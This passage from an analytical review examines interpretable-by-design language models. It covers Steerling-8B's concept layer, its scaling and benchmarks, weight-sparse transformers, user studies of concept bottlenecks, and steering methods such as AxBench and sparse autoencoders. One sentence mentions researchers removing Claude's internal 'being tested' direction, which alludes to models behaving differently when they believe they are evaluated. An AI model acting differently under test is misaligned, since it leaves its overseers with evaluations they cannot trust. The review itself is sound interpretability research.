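where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and L* is the lowest loss. The constants a and α differ between families, and a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A second formula estimates the limit that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Compute budgets | α | Estimated loss limit (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
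| Next-token | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09×10²⁰ | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09×10²⁰ | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

They conclude that the concept layer imposes a small, fixed offset instead of a penalty that grows with scale. But the offset is between the exponents, −0.060 and −0.070, so the ratio between the two losses still changes by about 2.3% with every tenfold increase in compute.

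Taken literally, the fits predict that models with concepts will eventually overtake ordinary ones, but Madsen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They added the same concept library to every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the small concept models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means that we can't separate a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow from a lasting loss of performance caused by concepts.

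The estimated limits don't help much in comparing models with and without concepts, because their intervals overlap in both pairs of families. For diffusion models with concepts, Madsen and colleagues gave an interval of 1.00 to 2.10 in June 2026, and by August it had widened to 0.14 to 2.47.

The paired families also share only two compute budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3×10¹⁹. Madsen and colleagues raised the budgets for the concept models because the results from the smallest ones were unreliable. They say the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets in the table span a factor of only about 50. Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer, extends the range to 7.6×10²², but there is no ordinary model in that part of the range to compare it with.

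Fits to small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This suggests that concept models scale predictably, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same training.

Madsen and colleagues also found that their interpretability measures improved with compute, which is evidence against a simple conflict between scale and interpretability. The trend predicted a concept-layer contribution of 0.915 to Steerling-8B's token scores, somewhat higher than the actual 0.876. Later training to follow instructions raised the contribution to 0.893, but the loss that measures overlap between named and unnamed concepts also rose, from 1.546 to 2.863.

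### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared the finished model with six open models of similar size from other organisations. The table gives scores on three of the seven benchmarks and the average over all seven. MMLU tests knowledge of school and professional subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
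|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six models. Madsen and colleagues consider this competitive because they estimate that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They also say Steerling-8B outperforms models trained with comparable budgets, which must refer to LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, the only two with lower averages.

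Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from GSM8K. Without that benchmark, it would be about 1.2 points behind LLaMA2 and 1.7 behind DeepSeek. It scored only 14.0 on GSM8K before an additional stage of training with more mathematics and code, so the lead probably reflects the choice of training data.

The data may also explain some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses. LLaDA is perhaps the closest comparison, since it is also a diffusion model of about the same size. Steerling-8B nearly matches LLaDA on HellaSwag but is far behind on MMLU and GSM8K. Madsen and colleagues attribute a fall in MMLU during training to hiding too many tokens, which is unrelated to concepts. The other models' scores also come from their developers' reports, and the tests may have been run differently.

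After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a set of six benchmarks. Of five comparable models, only LLaMA2 scored lower, at 27.9, and the best scored 55.4. The other models in these comparisons came out between 2023 and early 2025, so matching them would still leave Steerling-8B well behind the best models of 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, so there is no evidence yet from larger ones.

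None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the concept layer, because Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other organisations' models. We would need an 8-billion-parameter model with the same architecture, data and training schedule but no concepts to measure that effect.

They do have a controlled comparison of models with and without the residual, which they kept because small models performed worse without it. The small performance loss they claim for concepts therefore applies to a design that still lets unexplained information reach the output. Requiring every prediction to use only named concepts would presumably reduce performance much more, because it would mean removing the unnamed concepts as well as the residual.

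### Sparse weights instead of named concepts

A model can also have built-in structure without concept labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

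They then tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later component uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

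This approach explains much more of the computation than Steerling-8B's concept layer, which covers only the last step. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as ordinary models of similar capability. This is partly because current chips multiply full matrices efficiently but gain little from scattered zeros. For a fixed number of parameters, making a model sparser also made it less capable.

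When the researchers made the models larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both capability and interpretability improved. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models in capability. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones, and in early experiments they translated edits to a sparse model into edits that changed an ordinary model's output.

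*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have roles that can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. But if Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models are already interpretable, there is less reason to accept the performance loss from sparsity.

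### An experiment to measure the cost

The missing experiment is to train Steerling-8B again without its concept layer. The second model should use the same text in the same order, the same schedule for hiding tokens and the same total compute, including the few percent that the concept layer uses. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it would be expensive but feasible for a company that has done it once. Smaller pairs of models, with and without the layer, trained on identical compute budgets with several random seeds, would show whether the difference in loss grows or shrinks with scale.

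The researchers should then measure the concept model's loss with everything in place, without the residual, and with only the named concepts. They should also fit a sparse autoencoder to the ordinary model, allow it the same 160 active features per token, and measure the ordinary model's loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. Building the concepts in would be the better choice if the intact concept model matched the ordinary model and, without its residual, had a lower loss than the ordinary model had with the reconstructions. If its loss without the residual were no lower, performance would give little reason to build concepts in.

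## Whether the exposed structure helps people correct and steer a model

A somewhat weaker model may still be worth having if people can better understand why it gave an output, correct its mistakes, or steer what it writes. A method that helps with one of these can fail at another. For example, a list of concepts might show a doctor that a model overlooked a swollen joint, but give the doctor no way to make the model account for it. An engineer might steer a language model towards legal language without knowing why it avoided such language before.

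### Real users of concept bottlenecks

Most of the evidence that people can correct concept bottlenecks comes from simulations like those of Koh and colleagues, in which the "user" always enters the dataset's own labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with real people. In the first, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the second, 342 sorted photographs of two sparrow species.

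Each person classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model classified eight of the ten correctly. Some people worked alone, and some saw the model's answer. Others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. A final group could switch those concepts on and off and watch the model's answer change.

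| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone in both studies. But they were only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than people who saw just the model's answer, and these differences were not significant. They were also barely more accurate than the model alone, which would have scored 80%.

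Seeing the concepts did help people reject the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. So the concepts could help people understand an output even when they couldn't correct it.

Being able to change concepts made no clear difference with emails. With birds, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people, the bird group's accuracy was 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People who choose to change concepts may be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding those who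 never changed a concept made no difference with emails.

They conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to judge. This is plausible, since anyone can check a photograph for a striped chest, while people may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". But the bird task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts, so we can't tell from these studies which difference mattered. They also chose bird photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, which removed a common problem with this dataset.

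### Missed mistakes and long lists

Simulated users correct every concept they are told to correct and never introduce an error. In the bird study, people changed 33% of the concept values that were wrong and 5% of those that were right. At these rates, if 10 out of 100 values were wrong, people would change about three wrong values and four or five right ones. They would change more wrong values than right ones only if more than about 13% of the values were wrong. For emails, where the rates were 22% and 9%, the threshold is about 29%.

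People probably changed some correct values just to experiment, since the interface let them see what would happen. Even so, a simulation that assumes perfect corrections is likely to overstate how much real users can improve a model.

A 2023 study by Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that people may find models with many concepts impractical, and Bogani and colleagues cited this when they used only six. They didn't vary the number, so their results don't show how many concepts are too many. Six yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 64 classes, too few for the 200 species in the full bird dataset. At five seconds each, checking all 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird models would take more than nine minutes per photograph.

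Bogani and colleagues suggest that models for harder tasks should select a few relevant concepts for each case. M-CBM comes close, because about five concepts account for most of a class's score. Steerling-8B can use 160 concepts at every token, so a person can realistically inspect only the largest contributions.

### Correcting a language model's medical mistakes

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a language model's internal concepts could correct its mistakes. They used 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of which physicians judged to involve a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling-8B recognised only 51 of these 144.

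The researchers then edited the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Among the cases written by a physician, the best of their main settings corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Editing random concepts corrected 26 and made the model miss 29 it had caught. The best setting for the hazard concepts was zero, although one would expect activating them to help.

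This result counts against the claim that people can fix mistakes by editing concepts, but it is a weak test of the design. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could hardly tell them apart in the first place. Editing a concept can't supply medical knowledge that the model lacks. The study appeared in March 2026, and its main text doesn't specify whether its copy of Steerling-8B had received any training in steering.

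Basu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the hazards, or 73% with a more careful reading of the answers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Raising the top 20 didn't correct any wrong answers or make any correct ones wrong. However, the autoencoder was trained on only about 63,000 activations, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is not very sparse.

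Adding a single direction to the model's activations worked better. The direction was the difference between the model's average activation on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. The researchers computed the direction from these same cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

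### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for steering two of Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its replies. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i), and fluency (f). The overall score is

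3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. A fluent reply that follows the instruction but leaves out the concept scores zero.

They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. In the table, guessing would give a detection score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Both columns are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
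|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

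The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose sparse autoencoder features greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. So a direction that reliably detects a concept may do little to steer the model toward it.

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a prompt is a good choice for someone who just wants a poem about baseball. But a prompt can't replace every internal edit. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction that represented being tested to study how Claude would behave without that information. Telling Claude that it wasn't being tested might only have made it more likely to treat the situation as a test.

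### Choosing features by what they do

Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of the features the researchers chose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published descriptions, written by an automated system, are often shallow.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it eventually made the model just repeat "school". Another feature promoted "hair" without responding to that word in the input, and amplifying it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored highly on both detecting and producing the same words.

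One way to find useful sparse autoencoder features is to amplify each one once on a neutral prompt and check whether the words it should promote become more likely. At one layer of the larger Gemma model, removing features that failed a strict version of this test raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, compared with 0.602 for LoRA and 1.075 for prompting. AxBench originally reported 0.191 for sparse autoencoders at that layer, so part of the improvement over AxBench came from other differences in the set-up. Removing weak features also drops their concepts from the average, which probably leaves an easier set of concepts than the one used for LoRA and prompting.

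In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named features by matching their activity to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these named features, with the strength chosen separately for each, scored close to LoRA on several forums but below prompting. The gap with prompting almost disappeared when they scored only whether the concept was present, which suggests that the names were accurate and that steering lost points mainly by making the replies worse. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

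Choosing which features to steer with remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't always the best for producing it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use how close a feature's direction is to those of other features to partly predict how strongly it must be amplified. In Qwen3-8B, though, this predicted only whether a feature could steer at all, and the predictions were weaker in deep layers.

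### Readable units and steerable units

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the interpretability and steerability of 65,536 units in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image encoder. They counted a unit as interpretable if its activity closely matched a named concept. To measure steerability, they showed a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, set one unit to a high value, and asked for a one-word description. If a unit for "bread" is steerable, LLaVA should answer "bread".

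Of the units, 18.8% scored above average on both measures, 36.3% scored below average on both, and the rest were above average on just one. Because "weak" means below average here, we would expect most units to be weak on at least one measure. About 39% of units were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability, so if the two were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both, which is only slightly below the actual figure. How easy a unit is to interpret is therefore a poor guide to whether it can steer the model.

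The autoencoder also lacked many concepts that users might want. It covered 96% of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words.

Kulkarni and colleagues removed the weakest units, keeping about 30,000, and added a concept bottleneck for missing concepts, using labels from CLIP. Across three systems, interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. In the only system for which they report the two groups separately, the added units were more interpretable than the kept units (0.323 against 0.238) but less steerable (0.231 against 0.263). The steerability gain in that system came from removing weak units, although the added units were still more steerable than the removed ones.

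### Training Steerling-8B to respond to steering

Madsen and colleagues describe steering as a "closed-form edit", because each concept already has a vector that the model uses to compute its output. To steer towards "legal text", they add that concept's vector, K_c, to the hidden state h at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards:

h ← h + γ K_c / ‖K_c‖

where γ sets the strength. They choose γ separately for each concept, so that the direct effect on the most affected token is equally large for every concept.

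The researchers tested 72 random concepts after pretraining. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings. For prompting, they put the concept's name and description before the text.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
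| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before the further training, steering produced text that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the less frequent concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered the model.

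The model needed training to respond to its own concept vectors because steering inserts them into earlier layers, which had never received them during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues attribute both the poor text and the inactive concepts to this unfamiliar change, which does not meet their own validity condition.

Another reason is probably that the small network that detects a concept is separate from the vector that expresses it. For example, the network might detect "legal text" from the second number in the hidden state, while the concept's vector is (1, 0). Adding the vector would then change only the first number, so the concept's activation would stay at zero. This would be the same mismatch between detecting and producing that Arad and colleagues found in sparse autoencoder features.

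The further training therefore included four short phases in which the researchers inserted concept vectors and added two losses. The first, −log of the concept's activation, falls as the model detects the inserted concept more strongly. The second is −log of the total probability the model gives to words that are unusually common in text about the concept. If "court", "plaintiff" and similar words have a total probability of 0.1, the second loss is 2.30, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. These phases needed labels for individual tokens because training has to show the model where to express the concept.

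In a shorter trial, further training without the steering phases gave a combined score of 1.088, and adding them raised it to 1.189. General performance hardly changed. So the steering phases helped, but some of the improvement over 1.020 came from ordinary training.

Steering's final score of 1.148 is close to prompting's 1.156, but the prompting score comes from the model before further training. Prompting may have improved too, since the same training raised the model's knowledge and reasoning scores. The combined score is also computed from averages, so it can miss failures in individual texts. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and the combined score would be 1, even though every text had failed. Scoring each text separately before averaging gives 0.963 for steering after further training, but there is no matching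 figure for prompting.

These numbers can't be compared with AxBench's, which include a third rating and come from different models. But AxBench's results suggest that Steerling-8B's improvement may come more from training for steering than from building the concepts in from the start. ReFT-r1, which also learns to detect and steer at the same time, scored more than twice as high as the simple difference-between-averages method without changing the original model's weights.

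### A trial with matched models

Researchers could use the same pair of matched models, one with a concept layer and one without, to measure the layer's drawbacks and to test whether it helps people correct and steer a model. They would fit a sparse autoencoder to the model without the layer and train steering directions in both models on the same labelled tokens. Sorting fraudulent emails would be a suitable task because the answers can be checked and Bogani and colleagues have already shown that ordinary people can do it.

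The researchers would randomly assign people to see only the model's answer, its named concepts, or its sparse autoencoder features, and give another group only a box for writing prompts. To test understanding, they would ask people to predict how the model's answer changes when a sentence is removed from an email. To test correction, they would subtract the number of right answers people spoil from the number of wrong answers they fix, with random edits as a control. To test steering, they would ask people to make the model write a warning in a particular tone, and have others judge the results without knowing which method produced them. They would also show some participants six concepts and others 30 to test how many concepts a person can use.

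The concept layer would be worth some loss in performance if people using it corrected more mistakes than both the sparse autoencoder group and the prompting group. If prompting did just as well, the remaining reasons to build in concepts would be to understand and audit the model. A version of the experiment with photographs could add sliders for disentangled units, which none of these studies gave to users.
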